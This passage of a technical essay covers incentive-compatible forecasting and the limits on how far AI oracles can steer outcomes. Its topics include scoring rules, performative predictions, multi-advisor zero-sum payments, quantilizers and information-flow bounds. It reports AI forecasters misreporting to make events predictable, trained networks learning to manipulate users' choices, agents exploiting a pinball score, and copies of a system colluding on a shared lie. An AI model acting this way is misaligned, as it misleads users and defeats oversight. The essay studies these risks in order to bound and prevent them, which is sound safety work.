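| 100% if guilty, 0% if innocent | 0 | 0 | 30% | 100% |
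| 75% if guilty, 25% if innocent | 0.0625 | 0 | 30% | 100% |
| 50% in 60% of cases, 0% in the rest | 0 | 0.15 | 60% | 70% |
| 30% in every case | 0 | 0.21 | 0% | 70% |
| 50% in every case | 0.04 | 0.21 | 100% | 30% |

The forecasts of 75% and 25% are false, but a user can recover all the information in them by replacing each number with how often the event happened when the advisor gave that number. Foster and Hart prove that she can do this using only earlier cases and, in the long run, remove the whole calibration part from her score, whatever the sequence of events. This repair cannot recover information that the advisor has withheld. It also gives little protection against an advisor that swaps its labels halfway through, because each label then covers an even mix of outcomes over the whole period.

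Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by the Brier score instead of calibration alone. This would penalize the prosecutor, who scores 0.15 when he could have scored 0. But the judge can tell that he withheld something only if she knows he could have scored 0. An honest laboratory whose only test clears 40 of every 70 innocent defendants would give the same forecasts and get the same score. The prosecutor would pass a test that required him to beat the base rate, since forecasting 30% every time scores 0.21.

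### Paying for accuracy

The user could instead pay the advisor according to its Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule: an advisor who cares only about the payment does best by stating its true probability. An advisor with a stake in the decision may still misreport. Suppose the prosecutor gains 1 from each conviction and pays a penalty of w times the squared error. Calling an innocent defendant 50% likely to be guilty adds w/4 to his penalty, so he will do it unless w is at least 4. If he must also pass a calibration test, he has to pair each such defendant with a guilty one whom he also calls 50% likely to be guilty. This doubles the penalty, so a w of 2 is enough to deter him.

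Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, works out which payments remove an expert's motive to misreport. Suppose a mayor will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely enough, and the owner of the indoor venue will pay the weather forecaster a kickback if the mayor rents it. The mayor can pay the forecaster by a proper scoring rule and subtract the value of the kickback whenever she rents the venue. Boutilier proves that honest forecasting is the expert's best choice if and only if the payment is a proper score minus the expert's stake in the decision.

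The mayor therefore has to know the stake. If she knows it only to within δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. With the squared penalty, this limits any misreport to √(2δ/w), or ten percentage points when δ is 0.02 and w is 4. Boutilier notes that small misreports change the decision only near the mayor's threshold, where a wrong choice does her little harm. According to *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), the decision rule that serves the user best removes the scoring rule's incentive for honesty. Jain and Perchet leave open which statistical tests would make honest forecasting the advisor's best choice.

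### Comparing advisors

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, cite results showing that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that examines one advisor's forecasts case by case. They show that a second advisor changes this, using a cross-calibration test that checks how often the event occurs for each combination of forecasts. If one advisor says 40% and another says 30% about the same cases, the event's frequency cannot match both.

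An advisor who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass this test, whatever the others do. An ignorant advisor tested beside such an expert fails, unless the true process belongs to a topologically small set, which is not necessarily an improbable one. *Comparative testing of experts* (2008) also finds that comparing advisors overturns the negative result about single advisors. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a related test that compares how likely each advisor's forecasts made the observed events. Either this test identifies the informed advisor, or the ignorant advisor's forecasts were close to the informed one's.

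These theorems concern ignorance, but cross-calibration can also expose an advisor who withholds information. If an honest advisor who knows the facts testifies alongside the prosecutor, that advisor will rate some of the prosecutor's 50% cases at 100% and the rest at 0%. The defendants in the first group are all guilty and those in the second are all innocent, so the prosecutor's 50% rating fails the test in both groups. An honest laboratory that knew less than the other advisor would fail in the same way.

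Comparing calibrated advisors can help a user even when each advisor withholds information. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, describe two calibrated weather forecasters who only ever give the chance of rain as 1/3 or 2/3. One says 2/3 for the first third of the period and 1/3 afterwards. The other says 1/3 until the last third and then 2/3. Both can be calibrated only if the frequency of rain is 2/3 in the first third, 0 in the middle and 2/3 in the last. A user who compares the forecasts therefore learns that it never rains in the middle third, which neither forecaster revealed. In general, the forecasts may not determine the true probabilities. Guo and colleagues show how to compute the best payoff that calibration alone guarantees, and prove that it is never below what the user could get by following the best single advisor.

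By the same reasoning, a prosecutor has less influence if there are two. Suppose each gives a 50% chance of guilt to all the guilty defendants and to a random 3/7 of the innocent ones, chosen independently. The judge knows that anyone either prosecutor rates at 0% is innocent, so she convicts only those both rate at 50%. She then convicts about 43% of defendants instead of 60%, and judges 87% of all defendants correctly. But if the prosecutors agree on which innocent defendants to include, their forecasts are identical, both pass the cross-calibration test, and she convicts 60% again.

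## Forecasts that change the event they forecast

An advisor that cares only about its accuracy score has no reason to misreport if its forecasts don't affect the events it forecasts. If they do, it can also raise its score by making an event easier to predict. It may then steer the event even though it has no stake in the outcome.

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event. A forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to avoid the road. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played five rounds of a game, taking one or two boxes in each, while an AI system predicted their choice. When the system predicted "two" in every round, participants adapted to the prediction and its accuracy rose. When it always predicted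 "one", its accuracy stayed about the same.

### An advisor paid only for accuracy

Suppose an AI system forecasts whether a charity appeal will reach its target, and donors are more likely to give when success looks likely. If the system announces a probability p, the probability of success becomes r(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The appeal has a 30% chance of success after a forecast of 0% and an 80% chance after a forecast of 100%.

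A forecast p is a fixed point if announcing it makes the event's probability, r(p), equal to p. The only fixed point here is 60%. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) treat fixed points as the honest forecasts, because an advisor who announces one still believes it afterwards. They call a forecast performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score, taking into account its effect on the event.

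Suppose the charity pays the advisor by the Brier score, counted as a penalty. The advisor's expected score is

$$-\,r(p)\,(1-p)^2-\bigl(1-r(p)\bigr)\,p^2=-0.3+0.1p .$$

The average score rises with the announced probability p, so the advisor announces 100%. That announcement raises the appeal's chance of success to 80%, and the advisor scores −0.20 on average, compared with −0.24 for the honest forecast of 60%.

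Announcing 100% raises the calibration part of the advisor's penalty from 0 to 0.04 but lowers the refinement part from 0.24 to 0.16, because the event becomes more predictable. The advisor has no interest in the charity. If the response were 0.1 + 0.5p, with a fixed point of 20%, it would announce 0%, halving the appeal's chance from 20% to 10%.

### What a coarse format limits

Now suppose the advisor may announce only 25% or 75%. Its expected score is −0.275 if it announces 25% and −0.225 if it announces 75%, so it announces 75%, and the appeal's chance of success becomes 67.5%. This restriction reduces the excess over the honest 60% from 20 points to 7.5.

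The spread of the allowed numbers limits how much the advisor can steer the outcome. Moving the forecast by ten points moves the appeal's chance of success by five, so an advisor who can choose between 25% and 75% can change that chance by 25 points. If it could announce only 0% or 100%, it could change the chance by 50 points, as much as if it could choose any number. A list of a thousand numbers between 40% and 60% would let it change the chance by only ten points. This assumes that donors respond to each number as before, but donors who knew that the advisor could say only 25% or 75% might read "75%" as just "likely".

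A coarse format can also leave the advisor with more than one defensible answer, because more than one answer can be the closest available to the true chance that results from giving it. If the advisor announces 25%, the true chance becomes 42.5%, which is closer to 25% than to 75%. If the advisor announces 75%, the true chance becomes 67.5%, which is closer to 75%.

The same happens with yes-or-no answers if donors treat them as 100% and 0%. The appeal then has an 80% chance of success after a "yes" and a 30% chance after a "no". The advisor can honestly predict either result as the more likely one, and the choice changes the appeal's chance of success by 50 percentage points.

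### How influence bounds the misreport

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule solves the problem in general. For any such rule and any honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, they construct a response whose only fixed point is that forecast, but under which a different forecast has a higher expected score. Proper rules give honest forecasts of some probabilities higher expected scores than others. If the event follows the forecast closely enough, the advisor gains more by shifting the event to a higher-scoring probability than it loses by being slightly wrong. They also show that such failures are typical. If a smooth response is drawn at random from a broad class, the chance that a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both honest and optimal is zero.

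The size of the misreport depends on the advisor's influence and on the scoring rule. Write G(p) for the average score of an honest forecast of p. At an optimal forecast strictly between 0% and 100%,

$$p-r(p)=r'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)} .$$

For the Brier score, the fraction is p − ½, so the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability is the slope of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%.

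Let L be the most that the event's probability can move per unit change in the forecast. The forecast with the best expected Brier score differs from the event's resulting probability by at most L/2. If L is below 1, there is exactly one honest forecast, meaning one that equals the probability it produces, and the best-scoring forecast is within L/(2(1 − L)) of it. By the definition of L, the event's probability is then within L²/(2(1 − L)) of what it would be under the honest forecast.

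| Influence L | Largest gap between forecast and resulting probability | Largest distance from the honest forecast | Largest shift in the event's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 points | 5.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 12.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.3 | 15 points | 21.4 points | 6.4 points |
| 0.5 | 25 points | 50 points | 25 points |

So an advisor with little influence may misreport noticeably while hardly changing the event's probability. If the appeal's fixed point were still 60% but the slope were 0.2, the advisor would announce about 63%, and the chance of success would rise to 60.7%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that there is no useful general limit on the distance from a fixed point when L is 1 or more.

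To use these bounds, a user has to know L. A record of past forecasts and outcomes may not reveal it, because a forecast can match an outcome by predicting it or by causing it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing for this influence by changing the prediction and seeing whether the outcome changes.

Oesterheld and colleagues checked the bounds in simulations. With two outcomes and linear responses, the bounds are exact for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes, the gap between the forecast and the true probability shrinks again, because almost any forecast then comes close to making itself true. They also drew 1,000 random responses for events with five possible outcomes and solved 948 of them. The average error, the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities, was 0.10, which is about the error from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points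 and understating another by seven. A quarter of the errors exceeded 0.138. The forecasts' average distance from the fixed point was 0.152.

With two outcomes, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. If G(p) is $e^{Kp}$, the fraction in the formula is 1/K, so the error is at most L/K. But when L is 0.5, keeping the error within one percentage point requires K = 50, which makes the penalty for a small misreport about 70 billion times larger at 75% than at 25%. An advisor trained this way would have almost no reason to be accurate about less likely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has penalties that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can reduce the worst error below a level that is proportional to L when L is small.

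### When several forecasts would come true

Even with the error removed, a forecast can steer the outcome if there are several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts a bank run, and readers' reactions would make a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% accurate. Under the Brier score, the best forecast is 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely. If the system had to choose an honest forecast, 10% and 90% would earn the same score, so the score would give it no reason to prefer a fairly safe bank to a probable collapse. A calibration test would not separate the two forecasts either, since both are accurate. The exponential rule above would favor 90%.

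An advisor can arrive at a forecast without choosing it for its effects. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best prediction of the event when the event's probability is held at the level the forecast produced. Under a strictly proper rule, only fixed points are stable. Developers can look for one by repeatedly fitting the forecast to the latest outcomes, without rewarding the system for changing them. For the charity appeal, a first forecast of 50% leads to 55%, then 57.5%, and eventually 60%. For the bank, a first forecast of 50% eventually leads to 10%, while one of 70% leads to 90%. The starting point therefore determines whether the bank is likely to fail, though nobody chose it for that purpose.

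Training on past data resembles this procedure, because a new forecast cannot change old events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a system might still come to exploit its influence. The system might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers might keep whichever versions scored best after deployment, or a system trained only on history might generalize differently once its forecasts can affect events.

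Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a design that rules out selection by results. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not use the effects of its published forecasts to train it or to choose between versions. It can still predict what would happen if a given forecast were published. If several forecasts would each come true if published, separate code picks one by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, but the bound is small only if such predictors are rare at every level of training error and training does not favor them by accident. They argue for both conditions but do not prove that a real system would meet them.

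Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, would remove the choice by having the oracle report a range. The range runs from the event's probability when the oracle gives no information to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach from there. This assumes that readers respond smoothly, that a higher forecast never lowers the event's probability, and that the response to a range always falls within the responses to the individual numbers in it. If a bank run were 40% likely without a forecast and repeated questioning led to 10%, the newspaper would print "10% to 40%".

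Heitzig accepts that the answer will still influence people, since they ask in order to act on it. The rule is meant to leave the oracle no discretion over how it influences them. But the oracle has to estimate how readers would respond to answers it never gives, and outcomes can confirm only its estimate for the answer it gives. An oracle that misjudged the bank's starting probability as 65% instead of 40% would print "65% to 90%".

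### A fixed payment and an audit

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit that is more likely to catch the advisor misreporting the further its forecast is from the true probability. For the charity appeal, if the expected fine is w times the forecast's squared distance from 60%, the advisor announces 0.6 + 0.05/w, which is 65% when w = 1 and 60.5% when w = 10. Chan proves that in his two models of influence, no fine of any size makes any strictly proper scoring rule reward complete honesty, except for events with a true probability of 0%, 50% or 100%.

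He proposes paying the advisor a fixed amount instead of paying for accuracy. If only the audit then depends on the forecast, the advisor does best to announce the true probability, even if the fine is small.

The user then needs an audit that can recognize the true probability, which is what she originally asked for. Auditing is more realistic when an expert leaves evidence of what it believed. Chan's example is a subpoena for a financial institution's documents, but Chan says it is unclear how to impose anything similar on an algorithm.

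The "true" probability is also ambiguous in his model, because the forecast can change it. He uses the term for the probability before the forecast. In his second model of influence, a confident forecast pushes the event's probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. If a candidate starts with a 90% chance, the audited advisor announces 90%, and the candidate's chance falls to about 64%. A forecast of about 78% would match the candidate's chance after the announcement, but the audit would fine the advisor for giving it.

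A user can sometimes allow for a misreport instead of preventing it. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* studies agents who are paid for accuracy and also want approval for a project. Suppose the user wants to approve projects with at least a 60% chance of success, and approval is worth as much to the agent as 0.04 on the Brier score. She should approve only forecasts of 80% or more. An agent whose true chance is 60% loses 0.2², or 0.04, on average by claiming 80%, so only agents above 60% gain by making that claim to win approval. She approves the right projects even though some of the forecasts are false. This works only if she knows how much the agent values approval and the forecast affects only the approval, not the project's chance of success.

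### Forecasts for each possible response

Some forecasting questions have no correct answer, because announcing any forecast makes it wrong. Suppose a large outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and the government will order distancing if the forecast chance of an outbreak exceeds 50%. Any forecast above 50% makes the chance zero, and any other forecast makes it 100%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this example to argue for conditional forecasts. The advisor can correctly say that there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it, whatever the government then does.

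This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the government's decision. If people also stayed at home after reading the forecast, their response could change the chance of an outbreak under either policy. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist, for a user who knows only which variables affect which others, only when the conditions cover every path from the forecast to the outcome.

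Even then, the advisor may lie to influence which condition comes about. Suppose a firm asks about two suppliers, whose true chances of delivering on time are 50% and 25%, and picks the one with the higher forecast. If the advisor is honest, the firm picks the first supplier, and the advisor's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the advisor instead forecasts 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the firm picks the second and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The firm halves its chance of on-time delivery and never finds out that the forecast for the first supplier was false. The example comes from Othman and Sandholm, who proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single advisor if the firm always picks the option with the best forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules.

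Hudson's solution is to ask at least two advisors and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose two advisors both say 20% for the first supplier. Their scores are equal, so each receives zero. If one of them switches to the true probability, 50%, and the firm believes the more favorable forecast about each supplier, the firm picks the first supplier. The honest advisor's expected penalty is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one receives 0.09 on average. Neither benefits from steering the firm towards a predictable supplier, because the other's score would rise equally.

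Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the firm picks the option it would prefer if it knew the truth, and every advisor is honest about that option. He also proves that any rule with this property that is symmetric across outcomes, options and advisors must be zero-sum. The firm needs to observe only the result of the option it picks. It can search a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

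The proof assumes that all the advisors know the true probabilities. If they make different mistakes, a firm that always believes the more favorable forecast will tend to pick options that one of them has overrated. Hudson shows that with two advisors the firm can use the average forecast instead. The advisors must also care only about their scores, because two copies of a system with a shared aim could agree on the same lie and lose nothing. Broad options also leave room for steering. A professor who asks which restaurant to choose might still be steered towards a cheap, predictable meal once there, unless the options specify the meal.

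Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. He trained some of them with direct credit for influencing the user's choice. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the user's payoff stopped improving early. Networks trained on the zero-sum score kept becoming more accurate, and the user's payoff kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed most of the manipulation from networks that had already learned to manipulate.

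With a single advisor, the firm could base the advisor's pay on the firm's own results. Boeken and colleagues prove that the firm can add a bonus for accuracy if the bonus is always smaller than the difference in expected value between any two options. If on-time delivery is worth 1 to the firm, the two suppliers differ by 0.25 in expected value, so the firm could offer a bonus of 0.2 times one minus the Brier penalty. The advisor then earns 0.65 on average by being honest and about 0.41 by telling the lie. This works only if the firm can measure everything it values and knows in advance that no two options are nearly equal.

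Boeken and colleagues also suggest penalizing the advisor only for the gap between the forecast and the actual frequency of the event, so that the advisor gains nothing by making the event more predictable. For the charity appeal, the penalty would be 0.04 for announcing 100% and zero for announcing 60%. The user can estimate this penalty without bias from as few as two outcomes under each condition, by subtracting the part of the observed gap that chance would produce. She needs repeated cases under the same forecast, so the method doesn't work for one-off events. If several forecasts would each come true, as with the bank run, none of them is penalized.

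This score does not penalize the lie about the first supplier either, because the firm never uses that supplier and so never observes a gap. An earlier method by Chen and colleagues prevents this. The firm chooses at random, giving every option some chance, and divides each score by the probability of the option it picked. The advisor's expected score no longer depends on which option the firm is more likely to pick, so the advisor gains nothing by steering the choice. But a firm that uses the worse supplier once in a hundred orders must multiply that order's score by 100, and it must be willing to place that order.

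## How much a few bits can change an outcome

Most of the bounds so far depend on what the advisor wants, such as a fee, a conviction or a high score. An oracle's designers may not know what the system wants, or whether it wants anything. A few weaker bounds hold for any aim. They depend only on the number of allowed answers, or the information in them, and on what would happen if the user got a random answer or no answer.

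### A counting bound

Suppose a laboratory asks an oracle which of 1,024 compounds to make next, and makes the one it names. If the laboratory picked from the list at random, the chance of an explosion would be one in a million. However malicious and well informed the oracle is, it cannot raise that chance above 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%.

To prove this, let b(a, ω) be the probability of the bad event when the facts are ω and the answer is a, and let e be its probability when each of the k answers is equally likely. An answering rule gives answer a with some probability σ(a|ω), which is at most 1. Therefore

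$$\Pr(\text{bad event})=\mathbb{E}_\omega\sum_{a}\sigma(a\mid\omega)\,b(a,\omega)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\omega\sum_{a} b(a,\omega)=k\,e .$$

The last step holds because a random choice gives each of the k terms a weight of 1/k. The proof does not depend on the advisor's aims, and it holds even if the advisor knows all the facts.

The bound is exact when only one answer is risky. If a single compound explodes about once in a thousand attempts and the others never do, the oracle can name that compound. If all the compounds are equally risky, the oracle can't change the chance of an explosion. A designer who knows only e has to assume the first case.

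Each extra bit doubles the bound. With e at one in a million, 10 bits give 0.1% and 15 bits give 3.3%. At 20 bits, the bound, k times e, is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. A line of free text allows far more than a million different answers, so the bound is useful only for short lists of answers and rare events. For the judge who trusted an oracle completely, the bound holds but is too high to be reassuring. If the oracle tossed a coin between "guilty" and "innocent", she would convict an innocent person in 35% of cases. The bound for two answers is therefore 70%, and an oracle that always says "guilty" reaches it.

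The proof also assumes that the user responds to each answer in the same way however the advisor chose it. This assumption fails for the judge who knows the answering rule. If she knew that the answers were random, she would ignore them and convict nobody, so e would be zero. But under the prosecutor's best rule, she convicts 60% of defendants. The random baseline must therefore apply to users who react to a random answer as they would to a real one.

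Testing can rarely show that e is very small. After n random answers with no accident, a tester can be 95% confident only that e is below about 3/n. To have the same confidence that an oracle with 1,024 answers causes an accident at most 1% of the time, the laboratory would have to act on about 300,000 random answers without an accident. In practice, the laboratory has to estimate e mostly from what it knows about what the answers do.

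Asking more questions weakens the guarantee, and it weakens faster if harm can come from a combination of answers. If two answers are each chosen from a list of 1,024 and each can cause an accident only by itself, the risks add up to at most 0.2%. If an accident can depend on the combination, there are more than a million possible pairs, and the guarantee no longer limits the risk. For example, a trading system might decide every minute whether to buy or sell one share. Compared with a coin toss, a single decision can at most double the chance of anything it causes alone. But if another computer stores the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the file as a program, the trading system can write that program through its trades.

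### Quantilizers

The same inequality underlies the quantilizer, an AI design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the guarantee that picking from the top tenth does at most 10 times as much harm on average as picking from the base distribution, and picking from the top hundredth at most 100 times as much. This bound holds because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

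If the base distribution is a list of k equally likely answers, the top 1/k of the list is one answer. An oracle that always picks its favorite of the k answers is therefore a quantilizer with q = 1/k, and its guarantee is the factor k. A designer could get the same factor from a list of a million answers by having the system choose at random from its top 1/k, which would be its favorite 1,000 answers for a factor of 1,000. But that guarantee depends on the system drawing at random as intended, whereas ordinary software can enforce a short list.

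The guarantee holds for costs, which cannot be negative, but fails for net effects. Suppose a list contains two investments, one with a hidden gain of $100 and one with a hidden loss of $100. A random choice loses nothing on average, so a limit of twice the average loss would allow no loss at all, but an advisor can make the user lose $100. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when a guarantee still holds. If the hidden gains have an upper limit, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If only the hidden losses are limited, either copying the base distribution or maximizing the stated goal does better than quantilizing. If neither is limited, any departure from the base distribution can be arbitrarily bad.

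Repeated decisions cause the same problem as repeated questions. A system that picks from the top eighth in each of two separate decisions can make a harmful pair of actions 64 times as likely, compared with 8 times if it picks once from the top eighth of all pairs. MIRI also lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, using recordings of human play as the base distribution and a score that left out part of what the designer wanted. Systems trained only to maximize the score exploited it in all three games. In the pinball game, they trapped the ball between two bumpers and nudged the table forever. The quantilizers did better than these systems at what the designer wanted, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings in only one game. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game, where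 they did not clearly beat imitation. Carey points out that the trained quantilizers are only approximations and learn from a limited sample of play.

### Guessing a secret

Computer security has its own version of the factor k. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, measures a secret's vulnerability by the chance that an adversary would guess it correctly in one try. Minus the logarithm of that chance is the secret's min-entropy. Write V for the vulnerability before the adversary sees an answer and V′ for the average vulnerability afterwards. A bound in *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) gives, in the simplest case,

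$$\log_2\frac{V'}{V}\ \le\ \log_2\sum_{y}\max_{x}\Pr(y\mid x)\ \le\ \log_2 k ,$$

where x is the secret and y the answer. No probability exceeds 1, so the sum over k answers is at most k. An answer from a list of k can therefore multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most k.

The middle term can be much smaller than the last. Under the prosecutor's best rule, the largest probability of hearing "guilty" is 1 and the largest probability of hearing "innocent" is 4/7. These add up to 1.57, so his answer can multiply the judge's chance of a correct verdict by at most 1.57 instead of 2. It does so when guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, raising that chance from 50% to 79%. At the judge's prior of 0.3 the factor is exactly 1, because she is right 70% of the time with or without the answer, even though the answer carries 0.28 bits of Shannon information.

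*Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) shows that the largest possible increase in an adversary's chance of guessing correctly in one try is also the upper limit for any other way of scoring the adversary's success, for any prior, provided the scores are never negative. The limit applies to help as well as harm, so even a perfectly loyal advisor with k possible answers can multiply a user's expected gain by at most k.

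Smith introduced the measure because ordinary bits can be a very misleading measure of the threat. For example, suppose a password consists of 64 random binary digits. One program prints the whole password if its last three digits are zero and otherwise prints an error message. Another always prints the last eight digits. The first conveys about 8.2 bits on average and the second conveys 8. But an adversary who sees the first program's output can name the password in at least one case in eight, while an adversary who sees the second program's output has about a one in 72 quadrillion chance of guessing it.

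Counting the possible outputs would have distinguished the two programs, since the first has more than two quintillion and the second has only 256. The capacity bound for many decisions would not have distinguished them, because it limits only average information.

### What an answer can do to uncertainty

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found a limit of a different kind. They studied controllers, such as thermostats, that measure a system and then act on it. A user who reads an answer and then acts on the world fits the same description. Let X be the state of the world before she acts, A her action and X′ the state afterwards. Then

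$$H(X)-H(X')\ \le\ \Delta H_{\text{blind}}+I(X;A).$$

The left side is the fall in entropy, or how much more predictable her action makes the world. The first term on the right is the largest fall that any action chosen without information could achieve, from any starting probabilities. The second term is the mutual information between the state and her action, which is zero if she acts without information about the state.

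*Proof Explained* starts with the cases in which the user takes one particular action. In those cases she is indistinguishable from someone who always takes that action, so entropy can fall by at most ΔH_blind. Averaging over her actions gives H(X|A) − H(X′|A) ≤ ΔH_blind. Not knowing her action can't make the result less uncertain on average, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|A). Since I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A), it follows that H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A).

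Now suppose that everything she learns about the state comes from an advisor with k possible answers. Her action cannot carry more information about the state than the answer did, and the answer carries at most log₂ k bits. So

$$H(X)-H(X')\ \le\ \Delta H_{\text{blind}}+\log_2 k .$$

A yes-or-no answer lets a decision-maker reduce entropy by at most one bit more than the best action taken without an answer. With 1,024 possible answers, the limit is ten bits more.

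A coin under a cup is a case that reaches the bound exactly. The coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the user may turn the cup and coin over together or leave them alone. Without information, neither action makes the result more predictable, so the blind term is zero. If an advisor tells her which side is up, she can produce heads every time, so one bit of advice removes one bit of uncertainty. If the advisor is wrong 11% of the time, the answer carries half a bit of information and half a bit of uncertainty remains. Touchette and Lloyd use a mathematically identical example in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* to prove that the inequality cannot be improved in general.

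An advisor that always lied would make the coin land tails every time. Entropy would fall by the same one bit, because it measures how predictable the result is, regardless of whether anyone wanted it. The bound therefore applies whatever the advisor's aims are.

The bound is often loose. In an example from *Proof Explained*, a computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and the user enters a string of her own. If the two match, the result is 00000; otherwise, it is the computer's string. An advisor tells her the first four digits, and she guesses that the last is 1. This reduces the entropy of the result from 5 bits to 2.83, a fall of 2.17. The advice supplies 4 bits and the blind term is 1 bit, so the inequality allows a fall of up to 5.

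The blind term has to cover every starting point, not just the user's. Change the game so that a wrong guess produces a random string, and make the strings 1,000 digits long. Suppose the user knows that the computer's string is one of two, equally likely. With a one-bit answer she can match it every time, leaving no uncertainty. If she guesses, she is wrong half the time and about 501 bits remain. From this starting point, one bit of advice therefore leaves her with about 501 bits less uncertainty than guessing would. The inequality still holds. Somebody who started out certain of the string could also have left no uncertainty, without advice, so the blind term is zero, and the advised user's uncertainty fell by just one bit, from one to none.

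So the bound of log₂ k limits how much more the user can achieve with advice than the best blind action could achieve from the most favorable start. It doesn't limit the difference between following an advisor and ignoring it.

### Aiming at a goal

Entropy can also fall for reasons unrelated to success. Suppose it rains on half of all days and the user wants to be outdoors and dressed for the weather. If she stays at home, the outcome is predictable because she fails every time. The blind term already covers this way of removing uncertainty, so the inequality doesn't show how much information she would need to succeed.

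A 2026 extension of the inequality replaces entropy with the distance between the outcomes a user gets and the outcomes she wants. Its simplest case concerns a user who, with advice, always reaches her goal. Keep the frequencies of her actions the same, but let her choose among them without looking at the state, and let s(x) be her chance of success when the state is x. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log_2\frac{1}{s(x)}\right]\ \le\ I(X;A)\ \le\ \log_2 k .$$

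A person who takes an umbrella at random is dressed for the weather half the time, whether it rains or not. This makes the left side of the inequality one bit, so dressing suitably every day takes at least one bit of information about the weather. The general inequality includes a correction term for when the advised user sometimes misses her goal.

This version leads back to the counting bound. An advisor with k answers can make an event certain only if suitably chosen blind actions would produce it at least about once in k tries. An oracle limited to ten bits has 1,024 possible answers, so it can't guarantee an event that blind choice would produce less than once in 1,024 tries.

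### Why bits do not measure stakes

Restricting an answer to a few bits does not limit how much is at risk. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, whether a company is asking about a $1,000 order or a $1 billion takeover.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth once conjectured a stricter link between information and power, in which observing n bits of the world lets a system apply at most n more bits of optimization. He measured optimization by how many bits an onlooker could learn about a freely chosen message from the outcome the system produced. This counts the outcomes a system can choose among. The coin under the cup fits the conjecture. Without looking, the user cannot send any message through the coin. With one bit of observation, she can set it to heads or tails, which is one bit of optimization.

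A password lock is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose a machine takes a password of 50 random bits and a message of a million bits, and carries out the message only if the password is right. A user who has to guess the password succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so she conveys about a billionth of a bit per attempt on average. A user who knows the password conveys the full million bits, so 50 bits of observation have added almost a million bits of optimization, far above the conjecture's limit of 50.

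A single bit can have nearly as large an effect. A user who knows 49 of the 50 digits guesses the last one correctly half the time and conveys about 500,000 bits on average. Learning the last digit raises that average by another 500,000 bits, whereas learning the first digit, when she knew none of the others, raised it by about a billionth of a bit. The value of a bit of advice depends on what the user already knows and can do.

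The counterexample doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which limits a difference in entropy. Suppose the user wants the machine to carry out a particular message. If she knows the password, the machine certainly carries it out, and if she doesn't, the machine almost certainly does nothing. Both results are highly predictable, so their entropies differ little. Knowing the password mainly changes how many results she could have chosen, which is what Wentworth's measure counts.

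The counting bound also holds and is nearly exact here. The chance that the machine carries out any particular message rises from 1 in 2⁵⁰ to certainty, a factor of 2⁵⁰, the number of possible 50-bit answers. This calculation measures how much information multiplies the probability of an outcome, regardless of the outcome's size.

A login screen's password check has two results, so it reveals at most one bit about the password. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that for a random 64-digit binary password, the check reveals about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. The account it protects may be worth any amount, however little information the check reveals.

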